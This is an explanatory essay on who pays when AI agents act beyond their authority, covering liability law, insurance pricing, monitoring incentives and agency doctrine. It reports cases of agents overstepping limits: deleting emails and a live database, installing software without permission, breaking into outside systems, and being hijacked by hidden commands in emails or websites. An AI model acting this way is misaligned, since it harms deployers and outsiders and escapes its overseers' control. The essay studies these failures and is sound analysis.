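# Will liability and insurance put a price on unauthorized actions by AI agents?

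## Unauthorized actions, and how liability and insurance put a price on harm

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal in ordinary language, plans, and acts through software with little or no human review. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, order supplies and move money. An agent's deployer is the organization or person that puts it to work and gives it access. An agent's action is unauthorized if it goes beyond what either the deployer or the owner of an affected system permitted. Agents have deleted data they should have left alone, and in 2026 some broke into the computers of organizations that had no part in their task.

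Liability law determines who must pay for harm caused by an agent's unauthorized actions. Insurance spreads that cost and prices the risk in advance. In principle, the price gives deployers a reason to constrain their agents. In practice, this depends on several conditions, the most basic being that someone notices what the agent did.

### How an agent exceeds its permission

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) compares language models to copilots and agents to autopilots. For example, an agent can carry out an email fraud that a chatbot could only explain. An agent consists of a language model and surrounding software, known as scaffolding, that lets it break a goal into steps, store and retrieve information, and operate other programs such as a search engine or a payment service.

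In conventional software, an administrator sets exact rules about who may do what. An agent receives much of its authority through plain-language instructions, which leave room for interpretation, so what it is able to do can differ from what it is allowed to do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent which emails she might delete. The agent deletes some of them before returning its suggestions. This is an example of misused access, where the deployer deliberately gives an agent a login or a tool and the agent uses it for something outside the assignment. A coding agent from the company Replit also misused its access, on a larger scale, when it deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examines this case among others.

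To measure how often agents take unauthorized actions, Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases, expanded them into 286 test tasks, and ran four models through the tasks under three kinds of agent software. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The tasks reproduce situations in which agents had already gone wrong, and the test environment deliberately made the forbidden action possible, so the figure is not an estimate for everyday office work. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%), so overstepping does not require an attacker. They also overstepped at a similar rate whether the forbidden act did direct harm (17.9%) or none (20.8%). Because liability puts a price on harm rather than on disobedience, many unauthorized actions will never produce a claim.

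In an intrusion, an agent enters a system without the owner's permission. According to *AI Safety* (2026), agents run by the AI developer Anthropic compromised real outside systems through weak passwords and services that required no login. The owners of those systems had not authorized any access, regardless of what Anthropic had allowed its agents to do.

An outsider can also hijack an agent with text. According to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an agent generally reads its developer's instructions and the material it is working on as one combined input. An attacker can therefore hide commands in an email, a file or a website, and the agent may follow them. In tests from January 2025, on a model that is now several generations old, newly designed attacks succeeded 81% of the time, against 11% for the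 strongest attack in the existing test set. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes such attacks from harm by models that nobody has tampered with.

Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. A hijacked agent usually does its damage with access its deployer gave it, and an agent that starts with limited rights on a system may exploit a flaw to gain administrator rights.

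### Who can lose, and who can pay

Several parties may be involved when an agent causes harm. The user types the instruction. The deployer may be the user or the user's employer. An application developer builds the agent product, and a model provider trains and supplies the model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives Harvey and Cursor as examples of application developers, JP Morgan Chase as a deployer, and Anthropic and OpenAI as model providers. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a certification standard for agents and so has an interest in this market. The victim may be any of these parties or a stranger, and each of them may have an insurer.

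An AI agent cannot itself pay for the harm it causes. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt notes that the Restatement qualifies this with "at present" and that some scholars disagree, but the consensus is that software cannot be an agent in the legal sense. In practice, the actuary Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, agents are tools, and the law attributes their acts to their owners. The law is less settled on which owner is responsible, and for which acts.

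In a hypothetical case, a small hotel tells its AI purchasing agent to buy 40 dining chairs for no more than $10,000. The agent orders 240 chairs in the hotel's own colors for $60,000, and the furniture workshop builds them all before anyone at the hotel reads the confirmation. The 200 surplus chairs were priced at $50,000 but will sell for only $10,000 elsewhere because of their colors, so someone will lose $40,000.

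*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls such a deal an "unsanctioned transaction". It says the difficulty is that the other side then ships goods, sets stock aside or commits its own subcontractors, none of which is easy to reverse.

If the hotel has already paid and cannot get its money back, it has a first-party loss, meaning damage to its own business. If it refuses the chairs and the workshop sues, it faces third-party liability, meaning a debt to someone else who was harmed. Insurers treat these as different risks even though the chairs and the $40,000 are the same, and a policy that covers one may not cover the other. Misused access can produce either kind of loss. In an intrusion, the direct victim is an outsider who usually has no contract with the deployer. Hijacking adds a culprit, but the victim often cannot find or sue them.

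### The five links between a harm and a price

An unauthorized action carries a price only if someone detects the harm and traces it to a responsible party, the law makes that party liable, and the party actually pays. Insurers must also charge premiums that reflect this cost and vary with the buyer's precautions.

The workshop can easily detect the harm because it has a warehouse full of chairs. If the agent had instead added a few unneeded items to every weekly order, the overspending could have passed for normal business for years. Damage inside computer systems is even easier to miss. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) reconstructs an incident in which an agent read the word "continue" as permission to install software. A person noticed and stopped it within 12 minutes, but a second agent with an oversight role found the unauthorized package only about 18 hours later,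 and a later forensic review found 107 unauthorized directories. Anthropic learned of its agents' intrusions only when it reviewed past activity. More autonomy probably makes this problem worse. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) links rising autonomy to fewer chances for users to step in before an action takes effect.

Tracing an unauthorized action involves finding the deployment responsible and then working out whose mistake led to it. The victim of an intrusion may see only anonymous traffic. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as split between parties: the victim sees the harmful acts, the model provider holds logs tied to a customer account, and neither can match the two alone. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face contained the attack while OpenAI separately noticed something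 odd in one of its own tests. Nobody knew whose agent it was until the two companies connected their investigations. Chocron and colleagues propose planting distinctive text where the agent will read it and asking the provider to search its logs for that text. This method doesn't work for agents whose operators run the model on their own machines. The researchers also concede that ordinary investigation can solve individual cases, but they worry about the number of cases to come.

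Even the hotel can find it hard to work out whose mistake it was. A manager may have written a vague instruction, the application developer's software may have dropped the budget figure, or the model may have ignored it. The trace, which is the stored record of the agent's inputs, reasoning and actions, can show what happened if it exists and contains enough detail. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* notes that when an agent deletes emails through a general command line rather than a dedicated tool, an automatic check may be able to flag only that the command was unapproved, not which emails it deleted. Trout and colleagues write that without good logs, an insurer's claims staff have little to go on except the policyholder's account.

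Liability rules differ in what the victim has to prove. Under negligence, a party pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, for example by letting an agent place $60,000 orders without human approval. Strict liability requires no proof of fault. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) summarizes US law as applying strict liability to commercial sellers of defective products and to unusual activities that stay highly dangerous even when everyone is careful. Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrongful act because of their relationship, as employers do for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Weil and colleagues think courts could plausibly extend that rule to AI agents, though this is a prediction, not a description of current law.

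The workshop might not need any of these rules. It could argue that the order was a valid contract because the hotel's own conduct had led the workshop to believe the agent could buy on the hotel's behalf. This argument, which lawyers call apparent authority, may be the better one, since the general duty of care in negligence, as Weil and colleagues state it, concerns physical injuries, and the workshop has lost only money. If every argument fails, the workshop bears the loss and the hotel pays nothing for its agent's overspending.

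A victim who wins in court may still collect nothing if the defendant is "judgment-proof", meaning it has too few assets to pay. If the hotel has $5,000 in the bank and closes, the workshop bears most of the loss, and the hotel would have had little reason to worry about a bill larger than its savings. This is one argument for requiring insurance, as many places already do for drivers. Legal costs also reduce what victims recover, since a workshop that would have to spend $30,000 to recover $40,000 may settle for very little.

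### What the insurer adds

A premium is the price a buyer pays in advance for insurance cover. Insurers set it through underwriting, in which they assess a risk and decide whether to accept it and at what price. In the simplest case, the premium is the expected loss plus a margin. Suppose that each year one hotel in 50 loses $40,000 to an unwanted chair order if its agent can buy without approval, and one in 500 does if a manager must approve large orders. The expected losses are $800 and $80 a year. If the insurer keeps a fifth of each premium for costs and profit, it charges $1,000 and $100. Approving orders takes $400 of staff time a year but cuts the premium by $900, so the hotel saves $500 a year by requiring approval.

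If detection, tracing, liability and payment each succeed in four out of five of the cases that reach them, only 41% of harms (0.8⁴) end in a payment, and the premiums fall to about $410 and $41. Approval then saves $369 in premiums but still costs $400, so the hotel drops it, although it would have prevented $720 of expected harm a year. If any one of these steps failed completely, the premium for this risk would be zero. The same calculation applies to an uninsured hotel, except that it bears the expected payments itself instead of paying a premium.

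The policy's terms affect how a loss is split between the hotel and its insurer. A deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays first, and a limit is the most the insurer will pay. With a deductible of $5,000 and a limit of $25,000, a hotel that owes $40,000 pays the first $5,000, the insurer pays the next $25,000, and the hotel pays the last $10,000. A trigger is the event that must happen before the policy pays. If the hotel's policy pays only after someone breaks into its computers, it doesn't cover the chair order, because the agent used the login the hotel gave it. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from cover altogether.

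Many insurance policies do not mention AI. If such a policy still covers an agent's mistake, the coverage is called silent. Affirmative coverage names AI losses and charges for them. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was silent. Silent coverage may well compensate the workshop, but it does not encourage the hotel to be careful, because the insurer never asked about the agent and charges the same premium with or without an approval step.

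Insurance can also weaken the incentive it is supposed to pass on. Once insured, the hotel may stop bothering with approvals, which is called moral hazard. Deductibles exist partly to counter this, by leaving the policyholder with a share of every loss. Another problem, adverse selection, arises before the policy is sold, when the insurer cannot tell careful buyers from careless ones. Suppose the chain is intact, half the hotels require approval, and the insurer charges every hotel the average of $550. The careful hotels pay $550 for cover that costs $100 to provide, so many will decline it. The careless ones stay, losses per policy rise, and the premium climbs toward $1,000. To prevent this, the insurer has to find out which hotels really require approval and keep checking, because a manager can switch the requirement off the day after the policy begins.

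## Economic theory: when liability produces care and when it rewards not looking

The hotel's decision about approving orders is a small example of a problem economists have studied since the early 1970s. They ask how much someone should spend to prevent harm to others, and which legal rule leads them to spend that amount. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) sets out the standard model. A deployer spends x a year on care. The chance of harm, p(x), falls as x rises, though each further dollar lowers it by less. If the harm costs L, the total cost to society is x + p(x)L, and the best level of care minimizes this sum.

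For the hotel, approving large orders costs $400 a year and cuts expected losses from $800 to $80, so the total cost falls from $800 to $480. Suppose approving every order would cost $1,000 and cut expected losses to $40, for a total of $1,040. The extra $600 of care would prevent only another $40 of expected losses, so the best level of care is $400.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, the hotel bears the same total cost as society, x + p(x)L, so it spends $400 on care. Under negligence, the court sets a standard of care. If that standard is $400, the hotel can spend $400 and owe no damages, or take no care and face $800 in expected damages. Spending $1,000 would not reduce its liability any further. Both rules lead the hotel to take the same care, but under negligence the furniture workshop bears the remaining $80 of expected losses.

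Under strict liability, a judge needs to know only the size of the loss. Under negligence, the judge must also work out how much care was appropriate and how much the hotel took. The negligence standard therefore leaves out anything a court cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. For an agent, it might be how clearly the manager worded the instructions, or whether the person clicking "approve" read the order first. Strict liability gives the hotel a reason to take care over these things too.

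Victims can often prevent harm too. The workshop could have telephoned the hotel before cutting wood for 240 chairs, but under plain strict liability it would have no reason to, since it would recover its whole loss. Shavell's solution is a defense of contributory negligence, under which a victim who failed to take due care recovers nothing. With this defense, both sides take the right care under either rule if the court sets the standards correctly. The defense could matter in intrusions, where the owner of the affected system may have left a weak password. It also makes strict liability less simple to apply, because the court must judge the victim's care.

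Strict liability and negligence differ more in how much of a risky activity they lead people to do, a difference Shavell (1980) examined in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Suppose a hotel group is deciding how many purchasing agents to run. The first would be worth $2,000 a year to the group, the second $900 and the third $450. Each needs $400 of approvals and still leaves $80 of expected harm. Under strict liability the group pays for both, so each agent costs it $480 and it runs two. Under negligence a group that takes reasonable care pays only the $400, so it also runs the third, even though that agent costs the group and its suppliers $30 more than it is worth. This overuse grows with the harm that remains after reasonable care, so it matters most for agents that nobody yet knows how to make reliable.

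The 1980 comparison leaves out, by design, legal costs, the parties' dislike of risk and the fairness of the result. Legal costs alone could change the ranking, because under strict liability every loss can lead to a claim.

American courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, objects to the second condition, which makes strict liability harder to apply to agents as they become more common. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, because much of the benefit of these models goes to other people. Under strict liability, a developer that must pay for every misuse but collects only part of the benefit will hold back useful abilities,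 such as writing code that most users want for innocent purposes.

Shavell responds to this kind of argument by proposing to keep strict liability and subsidize the activity. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not help, because the developer would still gain by blocking the particular ability that might lead to a lawsuit. Only a subsidy aimed at that ability would offset the threat, and no legislature is likely to design one. This objection to strict liability is weaker for deployers. A hotel's AI purchasing agent mostly benefits the hotel, so making the hotel pay for the full harm would discourage little that is valuable to others.

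### Firms that cannot pay for the harm

All of this assumes that the deployer can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, drops that assumption. A firm with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as it would a $30,000 one. It therefore takes too little care, and it may enter businesses whose risks outweigh their benefits.

Negligence reduces the problem. Suppose the hotel can lose only what it has in the bank. Requiring approval for large orders lowers its yearly chance of losing that money by 1.8 percentage points, from 2% to 0.2%. Under strict liability, approval is worth its $400 cost only if the hotel has more than about $22,200. Under negligence, a careful hotel owes nothing, so approval removes the whole 2% risk and $20,000 is enough. A hotel with $5,000 skips approval under either rule.

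Whether negligence produces more care than strict liability depends on whether care takes effort or money. Shavell finds that negligence does, but he treats care as effort, which leaves the firm's assets untouched. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability produces more care when care costs money. Precautions for AI agents include both kinds. Software and reviewers' wages use up money that a victim might otherwise collect, while an owner's own attention does not.

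Ramakrishnan applies the insolvency argument to a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety program costs $10 million and cuts the chance of this harm from 2% to 1%. An advanced program costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced or comprehensive program.

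The arithmetic supports this for the advanced program only. The comprehensive program is best for society, with safety spending and expected harm totaling $400 million, against about $2 billion for the basic one. But the developer can lose no more than $5 billion. Under strict liability, its safety spending and expected liability total $60 million with the basic program, $75 million with the advanced one and $205 million with the comprehensive one, so it picks the basic one. Under negligence, if courts treat the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer picks that one, because it then pays $50 million and faces no liability. If courts require the comprehensive program, the developer goes back to the basic one and accepts the risk of liability. Its expected loss is only $100 million even with no safety program, so no liability rule limited to its assets can make it spend $200 million.

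Liability for past harm can further weaken a developer's incentive to take care. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer facing a ruinous judgment may take new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive it, because without those earnings it would go bankrupt anyway.

### What insurance changes

The firms that most need liability insurance have the least reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, if the firm with $30,000 buys cover for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of its premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims, so a firm with few assets may sensibly refuse. In the model, a firm that is indifferent to risk never buys cover, and a firm that dislikes risk buys it only once its assets pass a certain level.

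The firm's level of care then depends on whether the insurer can observe it. If the insurer can, and prices accordingly, the firm buys full cover and takes the best level of care. If it cannot, moral hazard leads the firm to buy partial cover and usually take too little care. Shavell expects insurers to do better with physical devices than with behavior, because a safety device is easy to verify and the quality of staff training is not. A hard spending limit on an agent is more like a device, but checking that a manager reads the orders means verifying behavior.

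Governments can make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. Uninsured, the hotel with $5,000 faces an expected loss of $100 without approvals, so it will not pay $400 for them. If it must carry $40,000 of cover from an insurer that checks for approvals, its premium, before any margin, is $800 without them and $80 with them, so spending $400 on approvals saves it $720. If the insurer cannot check, the hotel pays the same premium either way and no longer risks its own $5,000, so it has even less reason to pay for approvals than when it was uninsured. Compulsory insurance can also shut out small firms whose activity is worth having.

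Legal scholars disagree about how much insurers will do beyond charging a premium. Ben-Shahar and Logue, in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), described insurers as private regulators. An insurer receives claims from many policyholders, so it can learn which precautions work, and it can lose money if it gets them wrong. It can inspect premises, advise on safety, make cover conditional on precautions and turn away careless applicants. Ben-Shahar and Logue thought that in some fields insurers could regulate better than government agencies.

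Abraham and Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often lack the ability or the incentive to play this role. Safety research is expensive, and rival insurers can copy the results. When a risk is hard to understand, an insurer can protect itself more cheaply by capping or excluding coverage than by teaching policyholders to reduce the risk.

The hotel's premiums suggest why the incentive may be weak. An insurer that keeps a fifth of each premium earns $200 a year from a careless hotel paying $1,000 and $20 from a careful one paying $100. Competition may still force it to offer the careful hotel the lower price, since another insurer would. So the insurer has a reason to find out which hotels are careful, but much less reason to spend money making careless hotels careful. Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument is therefore strongest where precautions are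 already known and easy to check, and weakest for a new technology whose failures insurers are still learning about.

### Why a firm may prefer not to look

So far, care has affected the deployer's liability only by making harm less likely. Monitoring also produces evidence about the harm that still happens. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 1994) analyzes the consequences for companies whose employees commit crimes, and *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) extends the analysis to other forms of corporate liability.

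Arlen and Kraakman distinguish preventive measures from policing measures. Preventive measures, such as tight controls on cash, make misconduct harder or less rewarding without changing the chance that the authorities catch the firm. Policing measures, such as recording telephone calls, investigating suspicions and reporting the findings, make misconduct more likely to be discovered. Policing lowers the firm's expected liability by deterring some employees, but also raises it by exposing the misconduct that still occurs.

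In their numerical example, five employees commit an offense if the firm doesn't monitor them, and the authorities detect one in five offenses. With monitoring, only three employees offend, but the authorities detect half of the offenses. If the fine for each detected offense is F, the firm expects to pay F without monitoring and 1.5F with it, plus the cost of monitoring. Raising the fine widens the gap. Hamdani and Klement reach a similar conclusion about professional firms such as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after a criminal conviction. They argue that harsh penalties on the whole firm might discourage it from monitoring its members.

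The same thing can happen to a company that deploys an AI agent. Suppose the agent might cause an outsider a loss of $1,000,000. Without monitoring, the yearly chance of the loss is 2%, and the chance that the company is held liable for it is 30%. The company's expected liability is 2% × 30% × $1,000,000, or $6,000 a year. With monitoring, the chance of the loss falls to 1%, but the company's own records raise the chance of liability to 80%. Expected liability rises to $8,000, and the monitoring costs another $1,000. The company therefore saves $3,000 a year by not monitoring, although monitoring would cut the expected harm from $20,000 to $10,000.

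Monitoring would pay for itself only if the chance of liability stayed below 50%. Larger damages would not make it worthwhile. If the loss were $10,000,000, the company would expect to pay $60,000 without monitoring and $81,000 with it.

Monitoring deters human employees because they fear punishment, so Arlen and Kraakman worry about whether employees believe the firm's threats to monitor. A company can't deter an AI agent by firing or fining it. Monitoring an agent reduces harm mainly by letting someone stop a bad action early or correct the setup before the next one. That benefit doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs, which gives the company a firmer reason to monitor. But Kolt warns that monitoring and enforcement may fail for agents that act very fast and whose decisions nobody can interpret. If reviewers always act too late, monitoring produces evidence but doesn't prevent harm.

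The model also predicts that companies worried about lawsuits will favor safeguards that leave little evidence for plaintiffs. A spending limit that blocks a $60,000 order prevents harm and leaves little for a plaintiff to use, while a detailed trace, reviewed every week, prevents some harm but documents the rest. Such a company would spend much more on limits than on traces, even where traces would prevent more harm per dollar.

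A company's incentive to monitor its agent also depends on who suffers the loss. If the agent destroys the company's own data, the company bears the loss whether or not anyone can prove what happened. Monitoring then cuts its costs from $20,000 to $11,000, so the company will monitor. When the company and an outsider share the loss, monitoring saves the company money in this example once the company's share exceeds 25%. Companies are therefore likely to monitor their agents more closely inside their own systems than in other people's.

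Insurance does not remove the problem, because an insurer pays for liability, which may rise even as harm falls. In the example, the insurer expects to pay out $6,000 a year for a company that doesn't monitor and $8,000 for one that does, so an accurate premium would be higher for the company that monitors. An insurer might still demand monitoring, because records help it contest bad claims and tell good customers from bad. But the argument that safer companies pay less holds only where less harm also means lower payouts.

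### Legal rules that make monitoring pay

One remedy is to presume that a company is liable when its records are missing. European product liability law uses related presumptions. Suppose such a presumption raises the chance of liability for a company that doesn't monitor from 30% to 90%. Its expected liability rises to $18,000, compared with a total cost of $9,000 with monitoring, so it monitors.

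But a presumption helps only after someone has noticed the harm and identified the company. Suppose the original 30% was the product of a 40% chance that a victim gets this far and a 75% chance that the claim then succeeds. Even if the presumption made every such claim succeed, expected liability without monitoring would be only $8,000, which is less than $9,000, so the company would still prefer not to look. The presumption works only if the overall chance of liability without monitoring exceeds 45%. The rule would also have to specify what counts as adequate records, or companies would keep thin ones.

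Another remedy is to halve the damages for companies that monitor and report. The company's expected liability with monitoring then falls to $4,000. Including the cost of monitoring, its total is $5,000, compared with $6,000 without monitoring, so the company monitors. Each successful claimant receives only half the damages, but victims as a group still gain because their expected uncompensated harm falls from $14,000 a year to $6,000.

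The discount may not be enough to make the company report a loss it has found. Suppose it discovers a $1,000,000 loss in its records and could keep those records from everyone else. If it reports the loss, it faces an 80% chance of paying $500,000, or $400,000 on average. If it stays silent, it faces a 30% chance of paying $1,000,000, or $300,000 on average. Silence is cheaper unless the damages for a concealed loss exceed about $1,330,000. Arlen and Kraakman state more generally that the penalty for silence, multiplied by the chance of being caught, must be larger than the penalty after a report.

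They compare several other ways to correct the incentive. One divides the damages by the chance of liability, so that the company's expected payment for each loss is the same whether or not it monitors. In the example, a company that doesn't monitor would owe $1,000,000 ÷ 0.3, or about $3.3 million, for each proven loss, and one that monitors would owe $1,250,000. Another keeps the company's monitoring records out of any case against it. A third makes the company liable only if it failed to monitor properly. The table gives the company's expected yearly cost under each rule, including the $1,000 for monitoring.

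| Rule | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $6,000 | $9,000 |
| Presumed liability when records are missing | $18,000 | $9,000 |
| Half damages for monitoring and reporting | $6,000 | $5,000 |
| Damages divided by the chance of liability | $20,000 | $11,000 |
| Monitoring records kept out of court | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Liability only for failure to monitor | $6,000 | $1,000 |

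Every rule in the table except ordinary liability makes monitoring the cheaper choice, but each has a drawback. Dividing the damages by the chance of liability makes the company bear the full expected harm, so the company also chooses the right amount of activity. However, the court must estimate how often similar losses escape notice, and the rule fails if the company cannot pay $3.3 million. The company also still has a reason to stay silent about a loss it has already found.

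Keeping records out of court protects the company at the expense of victims, who would recover only 30% of their losses. Arlen and Kraakman also doubt that companies would trust this protection enough to report their own wrongdoing, because the authorities would have to ignore what they had just learned.

Making a company liable only for failing to monitor gives it the strongest incentive to monitor, but the company then pays $1,000 a year for an activity that still causes $10,000 of expected harm. It will therefore use its agents too much, for the same reason that the hotel group ran a third agent. The court must also know what good monitoring consists of, which changes quickly for agents.

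Arlen and Kraakman generally prefer to combine two levels of liability. The company always owes damages large enough to reflect the harm it causes, and it owes much more if it failed to monitor, investigate or report. The basic liability restrains activity and encourages prevention, while the extra penalty makes it worthwhile for the company to look for wrongdoing and report it. This combination is harder for courts to apply than any simple rule, because they must set both amounts and judge the quality of the monitoring.

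### Stronger liability for frontier developers

Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages frontier developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. Test results can help a plaintiff prove that the model caused the harm. They can also show the developer knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages, awarded on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct. Makers of drugs and chemicals have the same incentive not to investigate or disclose risks, but regulators require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable rules for AI and considers the gap especially serious because society depends on developers to discover what their models can do.

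The same logic can affect how a developer releases a model. If customers use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can keep logs of what they do. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, a victim of a cyberattack will find it much harder to prove which model the attacker used. The riskier form of release may therefore carry less liability. A court applying negligence can at least treat the choice of release as careless, but Ramakrishnan argues that under strict liability nothing offsets the advantage of being hard to trace.

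Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that fail to discover and disclose the harm they cause, or that fail to hire independent investigators. This resembles Arlen and Kraakman's extra penalty for companies that do not look. Ramakrishnan also suggests making executives personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had no independent investigators, but doubts that any such change would fully offset the incentive to stay ignorant, and concludes that developers need direct regulation before harm occurs.

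Weil, lead author of *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, wants to rely much more on liability. Weil argues that negligence cases depend on whether the developer skipped a particular precaution. When a model does something harmful that current science could neither predict nor prevent, a court may find no such precaution, and the developer avoids paying, whereas strict liability would make it pay. Ramakrishnan responds that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless, as courts have said of drugs too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan also reports finding no case in which a developer defended a model's dangerous misbehavior by calling it impossible to predict or prevent.

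In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Weil also proposes punitive damages for risks too large for anyone to insure or pay for. After a catastrophe, there may be no defendant able to pay, and perhaps no functioning court. Weil would therefore have courts award damages for that risk in smaller cases that reveal it, even if no person acted maliciously or recklessly.

For example, suppose a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 million loss that its developer can pay, and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe adds $1 million a year to expected harm. A developer with $5 billion in assets would count only $5,000 of that, because it can't lose more than it has. If courts add $100 million in punitive damages whenever the $10 million loss occurs, the developer's expected costs rise by $1 million a year, which roughly makes up the difference.

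The proposal addresses the insolvency problem directly, but it requires a court to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. It also works only if the precautions that prevent small losses also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, a developer could fix the minor faults that lead to lawsuits and leave the major danger in place.

Larger damages can also strengthen or weaken the incentive to monitor. Suppose damages rise from $1 million to $11 million in the earlier example, where monitoring raised the chance of liability from 30% to 80%. The company's saving from not monitoring grows from $3,000 a year to $23,000. If monitoring raised the chance of liability only to 40%, the company would instead save money by monitoring, and the larger damages would increase that saving from $1,000 a year to $21,000. Because monitoring halves the chance of harm, larger damages encourage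 it only if monitoring less than doubles the chance of liability, which in this example means raising it to less than 60%.

Much of the disagreement between Ramakrishnan and Weil depends on who can find the evidence. If developers hold almost all of it, stronger liability gives them more reason not to create it, as Ramakrishnan fears. If victims, researchers and other companies can often establish what happened independently, a developer gains little from ignorance, and Weil's case is much stronger. They also disagree about whether courts can judge when releasing a model is unreasonable, and whether governments could reward AI's wider benefits separately so that strict liability would not suppress them.

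These arguments depend on numbers that theory cannot supply. In the worked example, a company does not monitor its agent when an unmonitored loss has a 30% chance of leading to payment, but does so without any special rule once that chance passes 45%. Only data on real incidents can show the actual chance, which may differ between a deleted database, whose owner notices at once, and an intrusion into a stranger's server that is hard to notice. The theory also assumes that companies weigh expected costs and act on them, whereas a manager may monitor out of conscience, or avoid it because nobody wants to read the logs.

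## Court decisions and statutes on agents that exceed their authority

A victim's chance of winning a claim depends on how courts treat the company that deployed the AI agent. Courts have decided few cases about AI agents, so lawyers also draw on agency law, which covers people (agents) who act for others (principals). Lawyers disagree about how much of it applies to software.

### When a human agent goes too far

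Suppose a human purchasing manager had placed the hotel's $60,000 chair order despite the $10,000 budget. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, agents have actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on what the principal has told or shown them. The manager knew the budget, so the order falls outside that authority.

The hotel may still owe the price because of apparent authority. If the hotel had introduced the manager to the workshop as its furniture buyer and had paid for earlier large orders without complaint, the workshop could reasonably believe the manager was allowed to place this one too. The manager's assurances would not be enough, because the belief has to rest on something the hotel said or did.

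The hotel can also bind itself afterwards through ratification, which means approving an act the agent had no authority to perform. It ratifies the order if it learns the facts and then uses the chairs in its dining room. Ratification covers the whole transaction, so the hotel can't keep the 40 chairs it wanted and send back the other 200.

If none of these rules applies, the hotel owes nothing. The workshop can then sue the manager, because anyone who makes a contract on another's behalf implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so. If the hotel has to pay, it can try to recover its loss from the manager for ignoring the budget. Either way, the manager shares the risk. An AI purchasing agent can't share it, so the hotel and the workshop bear the whole loss between them.

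An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's wrongs, such as careless driving, only if they fall within the scope of employment. Disobeying the employer does not by itself take an act outside that scope. The employer is still liable when a delivery driver speeds against company rules, but probably not when the driver borrows the van for a weekend trip, because the trip serves no purpose of the employer. Companies are generally not vicariously liable for independent contractors, although they may be liable for their own carelessness in choosing or supervising one.

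### Treating the agent as a tool

The Restatement took the view in 2006 that computer programs are tools. Its official comment adds that when a program malfunctions in a way neither its designer nor its user expected, the user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty tool.

Under this view, a deployer can lose a defense. Only a person can have authority or exceed it, so an order the hotel places through a tool is the hotel's own order. The workshop doesn't have to prove apparent authority, and the hotel can't defend itself by arguing that its software ignored the budget.

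Nearly every U.S. state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew what they had agreed to. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts that electronic agents make, but only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress left it to other law to decide when an action is attributable.

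The uniform act's drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions. They recognized in their commentary that software might one day act autonomously, and they left courts to adapt the rules. The act lets individuals undo some mistakes they make while dealing with someone else's program, such as typing 240 instead of 40 on a website that offers no chance to correct the entry. That rule does not help a hotel whose own program made the error.

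The hotel's better argument is that it made a mistake. American contract law sometimes lets a party cancel a contract because of its own mistake, for example when the other side had reason to know of it. A workshop that had visited the hotel and seen a dining room with 40 seats might have had reason to ask about an order for 240 chairs. If the workshop also uses software to accept orders, it is unclear whose knowledge counts.

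In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered a trading program that sold cryptocurrency at roughly 250 times the market price after a fault at an exchange. The majority looked at what the programmer had known, reasoning that the program only carried out the programmer's instructions. That approach is much harder to apply to an agent that works out its own steps from a plain-English instruction.

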